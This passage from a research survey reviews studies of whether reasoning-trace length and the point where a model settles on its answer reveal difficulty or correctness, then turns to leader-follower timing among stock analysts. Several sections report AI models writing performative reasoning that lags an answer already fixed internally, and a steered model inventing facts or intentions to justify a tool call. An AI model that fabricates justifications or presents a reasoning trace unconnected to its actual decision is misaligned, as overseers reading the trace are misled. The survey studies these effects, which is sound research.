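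Althoubi attributes this to the different kinds of questions the two studies used. Trivia and multiple-choice questions need little working, so an ordinary model's responses hardly vary in length, and length is little help in judging whether they are right. Some competition mathematics problems need much more working than others, even from a model not trained to reason.

This explains much of the disagreement, but not the gap between ordinary and reasoning models in the first study, since both answered the same questions. Reasoning training may make length vary on tasks where it would otherwise vary little. Switching off reasoning in the Qwen3 models doesn't remove the effects of their reasoning training, so only the two Gemma models show what happens without that training.

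A third study supports Althoubi's narrower claim that length can be informative even in models without reasoning training. Wang (2026) found in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* that DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, also wrote more on relational reasoning problems that it got wrong.

The two sides also disagree about the words in the trace. Devic and colleagues attribute much of the signal to what they call forking tokens, words such as "maybe" that tend to appear where the model could have continued in many ways. For OpenThinker2, counting the 50 most uncertain tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for trace length in the same test. Counting only the most informative token on each dataset, often "maybe", gave 0.724.

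Althoubi argues that counting hedging words is just another way of measuring length, because a longer trace has room for more of them. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedging words had an AUROC of 0.807. Once Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474. Wang found a small effect that length does not explain. On visual puzzles, wrong traces had 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones, after allowing for length, the puzzle and the model.

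### Several attempts at one question

When one model attempts the same question several times, the question's difficulty cannot explain why some attempts are longer or more accurate. Much less evidence comes from repeated attempts like these. The closest large test, by Althoubi, compares ways to combine eight attempts. Plain majority voting picks the most common answer. Confidence-weighted voting gives some attempts more weight, for example because their traces are shorter.

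Althoubi weighted votes by each of six signals, including length, and by a formula that combined all six. Across eight configurations and five tests, this gave 280 comparisons with plain majority voting. None showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple comparisons. Without correction, only five improvements were significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 14.

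This result is stronger evidence about voting than about length. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time, since modest differences in weight seldom overturn a majority among eight votes. In the 1,010 cases where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Shorter attempts could therefore be slightly more reliable without improving the final choice. Althoubi also did not test methods that discard doubtful attempts before the vote.

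Voting is also less reliable with reasoning models because their wrong attempts tend to agree. Two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same MATH-500 problem matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on. If five of eight attempts share the same error, the vote weights would have to differ greatly for the right answer to win.

Signals other than length can do better with more attempts. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) collected 512 traces for each question and chose an answer based on how confidence changed along each trace. The method beat majority voting on both the 256 shortest traces and the 256 longest, which the paper separated to check whether length was behind the improvement.

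Some variation in length is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Zhai and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-R1 got a problem right on all three attempts, the shortest of the three traces was on average 16% shorter than one picked at random. Choosing the shortest trace on these problems would have saved some reading but not improved accuracy.

Length can also affect other measures of uncertainty. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *U-Space* that wrong answers are often longer and that many such measures implicitly rely on this. For example, a running total of the model's uncertainty at each token grows with every extra token. The researchers use an average per token instead.

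Several newer methods therefore measure what happens within a trace. Braun and colleagues combine the average uncertainty per token with a reading of the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning. Their score beat established methods on three models and four tests, including in comparisons that controlled for length. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses how uncertainty changes over a trace, such as how steeply it falls, and reached AUROCs of up to 0.807. *SELFDOUBT* compares how often expressions of doubt appear in a trace with how often the model checks its work, because length is more useful for some models than for others.

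Length is also partly independent of the model's own confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026), confidence hardly changed with the length of the reasoning for most models, and in the rest it rose for some and fell for others. This fits the finding that combining length with stated confidence works better than using either alone.

### Do people slow down on the same questions?

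If trace length reflects difficulty, models might write longer traces on the questions that people take longer to answer. Wang reports that De Varda and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in DeepSeek-R1 on seven reasoning tasks, and then in five other open models.

Wang also summarises later criticism. Dujmović (2026) objected that two systems can behave alike but work differently. Vankov and colleagues (2026) found that making models reason for longer barely changed their accuracy on five of six tasks, which casts doubt on the idea that the extra tokens are necessary. Hu (2026) argued that the text of a trace may be partly a performance and need not reflect how much computation the answer took. In reply, de Varda and colleagues defended the correlation but left its cause open.

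Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, looked for the same match in a task where a question's form does not reveal its difficulty. In the study, 120 people read the beginning and end of short stories and chose which of two explanations fitted better. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The right explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the wrong one is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone.

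Each person read 40 of the 160 stories. Longer stories take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of story length before comparing token counts with response times. The correlation was between 0.23 and 0.55 for seven reasoning models and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 30% of the variation in human response times. DeepSeek-R1's correlation of 0.33 was not reliably higher than DeepSeek-V3's, so this task gives only weak evidence that reasoning training produces the match.

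The match improved when Arthur averaged the token counts from many attempts at each question. For GPT-OSS-20B, 25 attempts raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, and for Qwen3-32B they raised it from 0.23 to 0.32. The increase for DeepSeek-R1, with ten attempts, was too small to be reliable. Part of the length of any single trace is thus random, and averaging leaves more of what the question itself contributes. (Arthur also changed how randomly the models chose their words, which may account for some of the improvement.)

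This correlation compares different questions. Wang examined cases where several people or models tried the same question and only some succeeded. The main data came from 400 visual puzzles, which people solved by editing a grid of coloured squares. Across puzzles, the rank correlation between trace length and human response time was 0.16 to 0.30, so models tended to write more on puzzles that took people longer.

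Among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successes lasted about 27% longer than their failures, whereas models wrote longer traces when they failed. The ratio of time spent on successes to time spent on failures was about half as large for models as for people.

Wang's explanation is that people give up when they see little hope of progress, while models persist. The quickest quarter of people's failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people apparently stopped early while others worked hard and still failed. The extra time people spent on successful attempts, compared with failed ones, was also greater on the hardest puzzles, where giving up is most tempting. That people gave up remains an inference, because the records don't show why they stopped. If the inference is right, people may give up because persisting takes up their time,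 while a model whose training ignored length isn't penalized for continuing.

Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang compared different models on the same puzzle, after adjusting for how much each usually wrote. Models that failed a puzzle tended to write more, relative to their usual length, than models that solved it. These data cannot show whether one model's failed attempts at a puzzle are longer than its own successful attempts at that puzzle.

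The result also varied with the task. On a set of 144 intuitive reasoning questions, the estimates were in the same direction as on the puzzles, although the estimate for people could have been due to chance. On relational reasoning problems, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. In a joint analysis of the 58 problems that both groups tried, the models' failed attempts were longer. Each model made only five to eight errors on these problems, too few to settle which result is right.

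### Length and rank among models

The evidence best supports trace length as a sign of how difficult a particular model finds a particular question. Trace length is a poor guide to which of two models is better. Suppose, in the model of K steps, that a question needs 8 successful steps. A strong system that succeeds on 80% of its attempts needs 10 attempts on average, and a weak one that succeeds on 40% needs 20. If both stop as soon as they finish, the strong system's trace is shorter on average. But if the strong system then adds 15 steps of checking, its trace averages 25 steps, which is longer than the weak system's 20.

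Padding on this scale is common enough to matter. Averaged over the ten length groups in Zhai and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,106 words per problem and was right 80% of the time. Qwen3 wrote 2,892 words and was right 81% of the time. R1-Distill-7B fell between them in length, at 1,576 words, but was right only 71% of the time. Someone who ranked the three by brevity would have put the weakest model second. (The paper's counts of right answers elsewhere imply lower accuracies for all three, but R1-Distill-7B comes last either way.)

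A trace's length is more informative when compared with the lengths of the same model's other traces on similar questions. In that study, a trace of about 2,500 words was among the longest fifth for DeepSeek-R1, where a typical group of traces of that length was right 62% of the time. For Qwen3, the same length was close to the middle of the range, and accuracy was 76%. An observer who did not know which model had written the trace, or how much that model usually writes, could not have told these cases apart by counting words.

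## When a model settles on its answer

A reasoning model's answer may stop changing long before the model stops writing. *Settle* (2026) tested this on MATH-500 by checking three models' answers at intervals during their traces. In 84% to 88% of the traces, the model reached the right answer and kept it at every later check, typically from a point 19% to 32% of the way through. Stopping at that point would have raised one model's accuracy from 86% to 94% with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but by only 1.4 points with a limit of 16,000. At the 8,000-token limit, the model had therefore probably lost most of the extra correct answers by running out of tokens after reaching them.

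How soon a model finds its answer is therefore closer to what an observer wants to know than the length of the whole trace, but it is much harder to measure.

### Three ways to look inside a trace

A *probe* is a small program that reads a model's answer from its activations, the numbers each layer of the network computes as it processes text. Researchers label each finished trace with the model's final answer, then train the probe to predict that answer from activations earlier in the trace.

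*Forced answering* needs no training. Researchers cut the trace off partway, add words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and see what the model writes next.

*Step-by-step tracking* repeats this after every sentence and records the probability of the model's most probable answer. If that probability runs 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.91 and 0.93, the model seems to have settled on its answer at the fourth sentence, which added 0.56 when no other sentence added more than 0.03.

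Forcing an answer can also create one that the model did not have. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, interrupted traces at the same points with two different wordings. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% in the final third. On one mathematics problem, a model answered 37 at ten interruptions in a row, then reached the right answer, 46. Across 684 traces, the first answer that successive interruptions agreed on was right 27.5% of the time, while the finished traces were right 85.2% of the time.

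### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes and forced answers with what a reader could learn from the text alone. The reader was another language model, which saw the trace so far and either named the answer or replied that it could not yet tell. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when a probe can predict the final answer from the activations but the reader can't yet tell it from the text.

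The experiments tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions. On MMLU-Redux, the probe predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, long before the reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the reader were both much less accurate at the start and improved gradually.

To measure this, the researchers compared how steeply the two accuracies rose over the trace. A difference of zero means that each written step improved the reader's accuracy as much as the probe's. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.435 and 0.227, so difficulty mattered less for that model.

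On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice with more than 90% confidence from the first step, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first favoured the answer for Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and its text and the probe's prediction changed together.

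If the later text adds little, stopping early should cause little loss of accuracy. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. On the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy, so much of the text was unnecessary there too.

Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, and 4.5% in the rest. They also argue that these second thoughts are genuine because they appear "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot, but their counts support a weaker claim.

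Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the full model settled on its answers sooner than the smallest version, but settling time could not rank the models between them. On MMLU-Redux, the probe could predict the full model's answers almost immediately. For the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. The versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters looked much alike.

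### One sentence that settles it

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked three models' answers sentence by sentence on mathematics, logic and science questions. They found that confidence usually rises suddenly rather than gradually. In traces from GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They call the sentence with the largest rise the *commitment boundary*.

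The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. As with trace length, a difference between two models on this measure may reflect how they write.

Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model was already right without reasoning, and every trace where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. Their results therefore describe questions on which written reasoning helped, and leave out the ones that models could answer most quickly.

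Before the boundary, some traces contained a confident guess that the model later abandoned. These traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer, so some long traces include a real change of answer.

To test whether the text after the boundary matters, the researchers altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. This comparison is biased towards their conclusion, because the model could still read the intact early part when the later part was corrupted, but had no other text to read when the early part was corrupted. Changing half the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text still had some influence.

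Scalena and colleagues then trained a probe to recognise the boundary as the model wrote, and stopped the trace there. They report savings of up to 55% with negligible loss. The 55% is the median saving for Gemma 4 on MATH-500, where the probe fired too early in 16% of traces. The accuracy loss was small only at the cautious settings. In their main accuracy test on MATH-500, the quickest setting saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy, while a more cautious one saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of just 6%.

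### Choosing a tool before thinking about it

Some of a model's choices can be predicted from its activations before it has written anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model would call an outside tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They trained a simple probe on activations from just before the first reasoning token in two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The probe predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on each of two tests. Its predictions before the reasoning matched its predictions at the end more than 80% of the time.

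Part of this accuracy may come from the request. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, a probe could learn to recognise the mismatch without detecting any decision.

The researchers therefore also changed the activations directly. They averaged the activations from cases that ended in a tool call, subtracted the average for cases that did not, and added or subtracted multiples of the difference while the model ran. This *steering* flipped 7% to 79% of the choices, depending on the model and the test. (In the detailed results for the strongest settings, the lowest figure is 11%.) Steering with a difference taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

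When steering changed the model's choice, the model often justified the new choice in its written reasoning. Qwen3-4B was asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, and at first it explained that it couldn't. After steering, it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100. On one test, two judge models gave the same classification to 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those cases, they found that the model had invented facts or intentions to justify the call.

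These results show that the activations influence the choice, but not that the choice was final before the reasoning began. The researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so the steering could have affected the choice before the reasoning began or by changing the reasoning itself.

Other choices seem to form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that could act or abstain. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning, hardly better than a text-only baseline's 0.631, but was 0.976 at the end.

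### The next word or the final answer?

Just before a model writes the name of an option, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name, whether or not the model will choose that option. A probe trained to find answers might be detecting this information instead. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by training two probes on the same activations, one to predict the next option the model would mention and the other to predict its final answer.

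The probes were placed just before the model first named a wrong option in a set of artificial reasoning puzzles. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, compared with 18.6% by chance. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result. The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it. The probe's accuracy rose from 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion to 85.7% one token before.

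Han and colleagues also tried to reproduce the finding in *Reasoning Theater* that a probe can read a model's final answer early in its reasoning trace. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through the trace, their probe identified the final answer 29.4% of the time, while always guessing the most common letter would have scored 26.7%. They don't consider this a refutation because the model was much smaller, the probe saw only 64 tokens at a time, and one of their controls failed.

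The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B ordinary multiple-choice questions and let the probe use the whole trace so far. The probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points for the final answer and by 23 for the next mention. It beat the baseline by 40 points even before the model had mentioned any option. The answer can therefore be read early in some settings, but the researchers could not identify what makes the difference.

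Dalton (2026) separately objects, in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, that a readable answer may not be one the model would give. Dalton interrupted three versions of Olmo 3 7B partway through long additions. They could often give the right sum before any reasoning, but accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. Interrupting a model in the middle of a column may produce a partial result, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the model had lost the sum.

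Dalton counts a model as settled once it answers correctly at every remaining interruption. Halfway through the reasoning, at most 18.8% of traces had settled in any version tested. At the 80% point, the highest figure was 44.4%.

### What would count as settling

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give a strict definition for yes-or-no questions. At each token they calculate

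δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where P is the probability that the model's next words would give that answer. The model has settled at the first point where δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, which means about 88% confidence, and never switches before the answer appears. On simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, Qwen3-4B settled on average 17 to 31 tokens before its answer was visible, in replies where the answer came after about 37 to 54 tokens.

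This definition requires the answer to last, but not to control what happens next. When Zhang and colleagues altered the activations to change δ, the written answer did not reliably change to match. Han and colleagues swapped the activations before one mention of an option with those before another. The next option mentioned changed as intended 70% of the time, but the final answer changed only 0.5% of the time.

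*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found larger effects by deleting the part of the activations associated with the answer token. In one 32-billion-parameter model, this changed whether the answer was right in up to 55% of cases. But the deletion might have stopped the model from writing that token without changing any decision it had made earlier.

Good evidence of settling would combine these tests. The model would give the same answer under several wordings and at every later interruption, and changing the internal signal at that point alone would change the final answer. None of these studies combines all three.

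In practice, nobody can tell whether a model has settled on its answer until the trace ends. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 rules that stop a model when its forced answers agree, and none met their standards for both accuracy and savings. One rule stopped 216 traces on answers that the model would later have abandoned. This prevented a correction in 155 traces and preserved a right answer in 16. A method that measured the model's confidence at natural pauses did better, saving 28% of the tokens while losing half a percentage point of accuracy.

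### Answers with no written reasoning

A language model that answers before writing any reasoning may have recalled the answer, guessed it, or calculated it. Calculation is possible because the model passes the whole question through many layers before it writes its first token, and those layers can perform some of the steps it would otherwise write out.

Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles about the order of five or seven objects. It solved 58% when it had to answer at once and 85% when it could write out its reasoning. Guessing would have solved about 17%. In Dalton's experiment, asking the final Olmo version to show its working raised its accuracy on addition by only 6.2 percentage points over answering directly. Two earlier versions showed no significant gain. The model probably calculated most of the longer test sums rather than recalled them, because Dalton found few of them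 in its public post-training data, and there are about 81 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers.

A model can work out only so much before it starts writing. On Han and colleagues' artificial puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance without written reasoning and got 51% right with it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) asked models for birth years that they could find only by first identifying another person. Nearly every model could recall a single birth year. On the two-step questions, however, only the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%, and most scored close to chance. Leading models are much larger and have trained on far more text, so they can probably combine more steps before writing.

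### Settled early, and wrong

Models also settle early on wrong answers. *Concise-9B* (2026) found that 65% to 67% of a trace came after the answer had stopped changing when the final answer was right, and 59% when it was wrong. This difference is small, which limits its use as a signal of whether an answer is right. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a model that reasons about pictures slightly favoured the right option before it began reasoning, but it settled on a wrong one after the first quarter of its reasoning, and the rest did not correct this.

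A probe is trained to predict the model's answer, so it does not solve this problem. On 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, Han and colleagues' probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

Early settling can mean that a question was easy for the model or that the model jumped to a conclusion. Suppose two models each settle within the first tenth of the trace on 60 questions out of 100, but the first gets 57 of those right and the second gets 30. Their settling times are identical, so we need an answer key to tell that the second model often jumped to a conclusion.

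*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a question that Qwen3-8B almost always gets wrong. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the user should drive. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies and driving in 10. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 4,096 tokens, it still recommended walking in at least 85% of sampled replies under every set of instructions.

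Jo then used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before Qwen3-8B gave its recommendation, this reader answered "walk" in 15 of 22 replies, compared with 17% of the time on unrelated text. (The method is delicate. When the recommendation was already in view, the reader identified it in 11 of 16 cases if Jo offered the two options, but in 2 of 16 if Jo asked an open question.)

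Nine of the ten replies that recommended driving were generated with reasoning switched on. Jo examined six of the ten, and in five the activations still pointed to walking just before the model recommended driving. Six replies are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the model got this question right mainly when it switched late from walking to driving.

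## Who leads and who follows among forecasters

When several forecasters face the same question, an observer can record the order in which they answer as well as how long each one takes. The best-studied group is stock analysts, whom banks and brokerage firms employ to predict companies' quarterly or annual earnings per share. The I/B/E/S database holds their dated forecasts, and each company eventually announces its actual earnings. Analysts can also copy each other, since, as Cohn and Juergens (2014) note in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other’s Forecasts?*, they have been able to see each other's forecasts almost immediately since the early 1990s and can respond within hours.

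### The leader-follower ratio

A leader tends to forecast after a quiet spell, and rivals soon follow, while a follower joins a burst of forecasts already under way. Cooper, Day and Lewis (2001), in *Following the leader*, measured this with a *leader-follower ratio*. For a given forecast, the ratio is the total number of days back to each of the last few forecasts by other analysts, divided by the total number of days ahead to each of the next few. If the last two came 20 and 10 days before and the next two came 2 and 3 days after, the ratio is 30/5 = 6. A ratio above 1 suggests a leader, and one below 1 a follower.

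A high ratio can also be luck. Wang (2006), in *Leaders and Followers among Security Analysts*, a study of technology stocks, explains the significance test. Let N be the number of forecasts counted on each side, T₀ the total days before and T₁ the total days after:

ratio = T₀ / T₁

Suppose each rival is equally likely to forecast on any day, whatever the others do. The waiting times then follow an exponential distribution, and the ratio follows an F distribution with 2N and 2N degrees of freedom, where N is the number of forecasts on each side. With two forecasts on each side, chance alone would produce a ratio of 6 or more about 5.5% of the time.

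Wang counts five rival forecasts on each side of an analyst's forecast. In the example of a leader, rivals forecast 12, 10, 8, 7 and 5 days before and 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 days after, so the ratio is 42/20 = 2.1. (The study mistakenly adds the first five numbers up to 52 and gets 2.6.) Chance would produce a ratio of 2.1 or more about 13% of the time, so a single forecast is weak evidence that an analyst leads. Wang therefore included only analysts with at least five forecasts. If the combined totals from five independent forecasts still gave 2.1, the probability of a ratio that high by chance would be below 1%.

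The test's weak point is its assumption that rivals forecast independently. Analysts revise in bursts when there is news, and the first to revise in each burst will have a long gap before their forecast and a short one after, even if everyone read the same press release. Wang removed the most obvious bursts by dropping forecasts made within five days of an earnings announcement, and also dropped days with more than one forecast. The test still found no leaders at some companies and too many at others, so Wang added quotas, such as one leader for a company with two to five analysts.

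### What leaders were better at

Cooper and colleagues compared three ways to rank analysts: by timeliness, by the unusual trading volume around their forecasts, and by accuracy. The leaders they identified by timeliness moved share prices more than followers did. The researchers concluded that timeliness gave the most informative of the three rankings.

A move in the share price shows that investors treated a forecast as news, but not that the forecast was right. Wang also found that leaders moved prices more than followers but were no more accurate. Wang ranked the analysts covering each company from 0 (least accurate) to 1 (most accurate). Half a year before the end of the financial year, leaders averaged 0.486 and followers 0.512, which roughly means that a leader was more accurate than a follower about 48% of the time. A quarter before the end of the year, the difference was not significant.

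Leaders' forecasts were further from the average of earlier forecasts, scoring 0.523 on a similar scale, compared with 0.485 for followers. A forecast that repeats the average can be quite accurate without giving investors new information, so it makes sense that leaders moved prices more while being no more accurate. Which group is more competent depends on whether an analyst's job is to be accurate or to add new information.

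If leadership reflected a lasting skill, the same analysts should lead year after year. In Wang's sample, 31.7% of analysts led on at least one company in a given year, 10.9% did so two years running and 4.6% three years running. If a random 31.7% of analysts had led each year, 10.1% would have led two years running and 3.2% three years running. The excess over chance is small, and some of it may come from analysts who cover many companies and so have more chances to lead.

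### Who should go first, in theory

Ilan Guttman's model of forecast timing, published in 2010, offers a reason why skilled analysts might forecast early or late. As Kim and Song (2009) describe it in *Analyst Characteristics and the Timing of Forecast Revision*, each analyst starts with some private information, and both public and private information improve with time. Waiting makes a forecast more precise but less timely, because the public knows more by then. Other things being equal, analysts who start with more precise information forecast earlier, and analysts who learn faster forecast later.

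In a simplified example, an analyst's reward depends on how much the forecast improves on the public consensus. The consensus is off by 10 cents now and will be off by 7 in a month and 5 in two months. Analyst A's forecast is off by 4 cents and A will learn nothing more, so it would improve on the consensus by 6 cents now but by only 3 in a month. Analyst B's error is 9 cents now, 3 in a month and 2 in two months, giving improvements of 1, 4 and 3 cents. A should therefore forecast now and B in a month. A leads, but B's forecast is more accurate, with an error of 3 cents compared with A's 4.

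Analyst A is better informed at the start and B is better at finding things out, but the order in which they forecast cannot show which skill matters more. B forecasts later but gains nothing from seeing A's forecast in this example, so not every late forecaster is waiting to copy.

Aghamolla (2016), in *Essay on Analyst Herding*, adds the temptation to copy. In this model, two analysts would each like to see the other's forecast first, but each loses by waiting, and either may know nothing. The analyst who is more likely to be informed, has more precise information or is less biased forecasts earlier on average. Aghamolla argues that this fits the findings of several studies, including that of Cooper and colleagues.

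In Aghamolla's model, followers still use their own information, so they don't necessarily copy the leader. According to Aghamolla, *Timeliness of analysts' forecasts* (Shroff, Venkataraman and Xin, 2014) similarly found that forecasts issued after the leader's also contain material information.

### Later forecasters know more

A forecast made a week before a company reports its earnings should be more accurate than one made three months before, even if the same person made both. Comparing raw errors is therefore unfair to anyone who goes early. Wang's solution was to compare forecasts outstanding at the same date. Kim and Song used a measure called relative forecast error, which they took from earlier work by Ivkovic and Jegadeesh:

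relative error = error of the new forecast − error of the consensus the day before

Suppose a company goes on to earn $1.10 per share. Early in the quarter, the consensus is $1.00 and one analyst forecasts $1.06, so the relative error is 4 − 10 = −6 cents. Near the end, the consensus is $1.09 and another analyst forecasts $1.08, so the relative error is 2 − 1 = +1 cent. The second forecast was more accurate, but only the first improved on the consensus.

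Kim and Song studied 242,670 revisions of quarterly forecasts from 1990 to 2005, using each analyst's first revision after the previous quarter's results. Analysts with more experience, a better record of accuracy, a larger employer or fewer industries to cover tended to revise later in the quarter. Later revisions also improved more on the consensus, even after Kim and Song accounted for differences between the analysts.

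The studies measure "early" differently, so this need not contradict the idea that the best-informed analysts lead. Kim and Song count days since the last earnings announcement, whereas the leader-follower ratio compares an analyst with rivals. Someone who revises on day 50 is late by the first measure, but is a leader by the second if nobody else has revised for weeks and several rivals follow on days 51 and 52.

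*The timing and value of forecast and recommendation revisions* (Ivkovic and Jegadeesh, 2004) found that revisions are least informative at the start of the quarter, in the week after an earnings announcement. An analyst can revise quickly then by working through the figures the company has just published. Kim and Song's result suggests that abler analysts rely more on what they find out for themselves, which takes longer. Wang's version of the ratio leaves out most of the revisions made in the rush after an announcement, so merely processing the company's figures quickly does less to raise an analyst's ratio.

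A better test would therefore restart the clock at each announcement and compare only analysts who forecast in the same phase, rather than rank all analysts by date over the whole quarter.

### Reacting to the same news

One analyst may revise a forecast soon after another because the second copied the first, or because both received the same news and one was slower to publish. The ratio cannot distinguish between these cases. Cooper and colleagues found that analysts' revisions were related to recent changes in the share price, so even an analyst who leads the others may be following the market.

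The market usually leads analysts. *Of leaders and followers* used 36 years of data to estimate what share of new information about companies came from analysts rather than from investors' trading. The share was 4.6% by one measure and 18.0% by another. It was smaller for companies that many analysts covered, which the study attributes to herding, since an individual analyst may hesitate to oppose a strong consensus.

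Errors in the recorded times can also change who appears to lead. Bradley (2016) reports that, for stock recommendations issued during trading hours, the times in I/B/E/S are systematically later than those on the newswires, so a recommendation can seem to follow news that it preceded. This delay matters little if researchers measure timing in days, but it can reverse the order if they measure in minutes.

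Cohn and Juergens found a way to separate copying from shared news. They looked at sets of three forecasts for the same company: one analyst's forecast, the next forecast by a second analyst, and the first analyst's revision. If the first analyst forecasts $1.00, the second forecasts $1.10 and the first revises to $1.03, the first has closed 30% of the gap. Part of this revision may be due to news that arrived between the first two forecasts, which only the second analyst had taken into account. Less news can have arrived between those two forecasts if they are closer together.

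They therefore plotted the share of the gap closed against the number of days between the first two forecasts and extended the line back to zero days. Any share closed at zero days should reflect influence rather than shared news. They used 247,032 sets of three forecasts issued between 1983 and 2009. At zero days, R closed 21% to 36% of the gap, depending on the method. Each extra day added about half a percentage point, so it would take 45 to 70 days of shared news to move R as much as the other analyst's forecast did.

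They also gave every ordered pair of analysts its own baseline, counting "A follows B" separately from "B follows A", in case weak analysts habitually wait for strong ones. As a further check, they compared influence across periods. It was greatest between 1992 and 2000, when analysts could see each other's forecasts quickly and some still had privileged access to company managers. It was lower before 1992, when forecasts spread slowly, and after late 2000, when a US rule restricted that access.

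The estimate could still be too high for a reason unrelated to copying. Suppose analyst I discovers something true and the company confirms it two weeks later. R will then move towards I's figure without having paid any attention to I. The calculation would count I's foresight as influence. This mistake might not matter to an observer who wants to know which analysts are competent, but it should matter to someone who wants to know whether R thinks independently.

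Reputable analysts had more influence than others, and habitual optimists had less. More influential analysts were more likely to become "All-Stars" in *Institutional Investor* magazine's rankings, to move to a more prestigious firm and to stay in the profession, even after Cohn and Juergens controlled for their average accuracy.

### Paid to be quick, afraid to be wrong

Analysts have reasons to forecast early that are unrelated to what they know. Brokerage firms earn commissions when clients trade, and *Analysts' Dynamic Decisions* explains that the trading volume an analyst generates is an important measure of the analyst's contribution to the firm. Earlier forecasts generate more trading. If commissions were all that mattered, every analyst would do best to forecast early, and an early forecast would not be evidence of ability.

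The consequences of a bad record prevent this. Investors learn to ignore analysts who are often wrong, and those analysts may lose their jobs. This is much like the earlier example of a bonus for answering early and a fine for mistakes, in which only the strong system gains by answering early. According to Kim and Song, analysts can't avoid the problem by revising often, because a second forecast soon after the first suggests that the first was poor.

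Researchers mostly deal with pay indirectly. Wang compares leaders and followers on accuracy as well as on their effect on the market, since a rushed forecast can attract trading and still be wrong. Kim and Song allow for the size of the analyst's employer, though firms of the same size may pay differently. Cohn and Juergens' baseline for each pair removes any lasting difference between two analysts, including in how their firms pay them. It would not remove a change in pay or a special incentive to forecast quickly on one stock.

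Fear of losing their jobs, however, gives inexperienced analysts a reason to wait and stay near the consensus. Kim and Song cite research by Hong, Kubik and Solomon, who found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold forecasts, even at the same level of accuracy. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger firm.

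Analysts with better records stand apart from the crowd, but so do analysts with more experience. A talented newcomer may look like a follower because a bold mistake would do them so much harm, so judging ability fairly from behaviour requires comparing analysts with similar amounts of experience.

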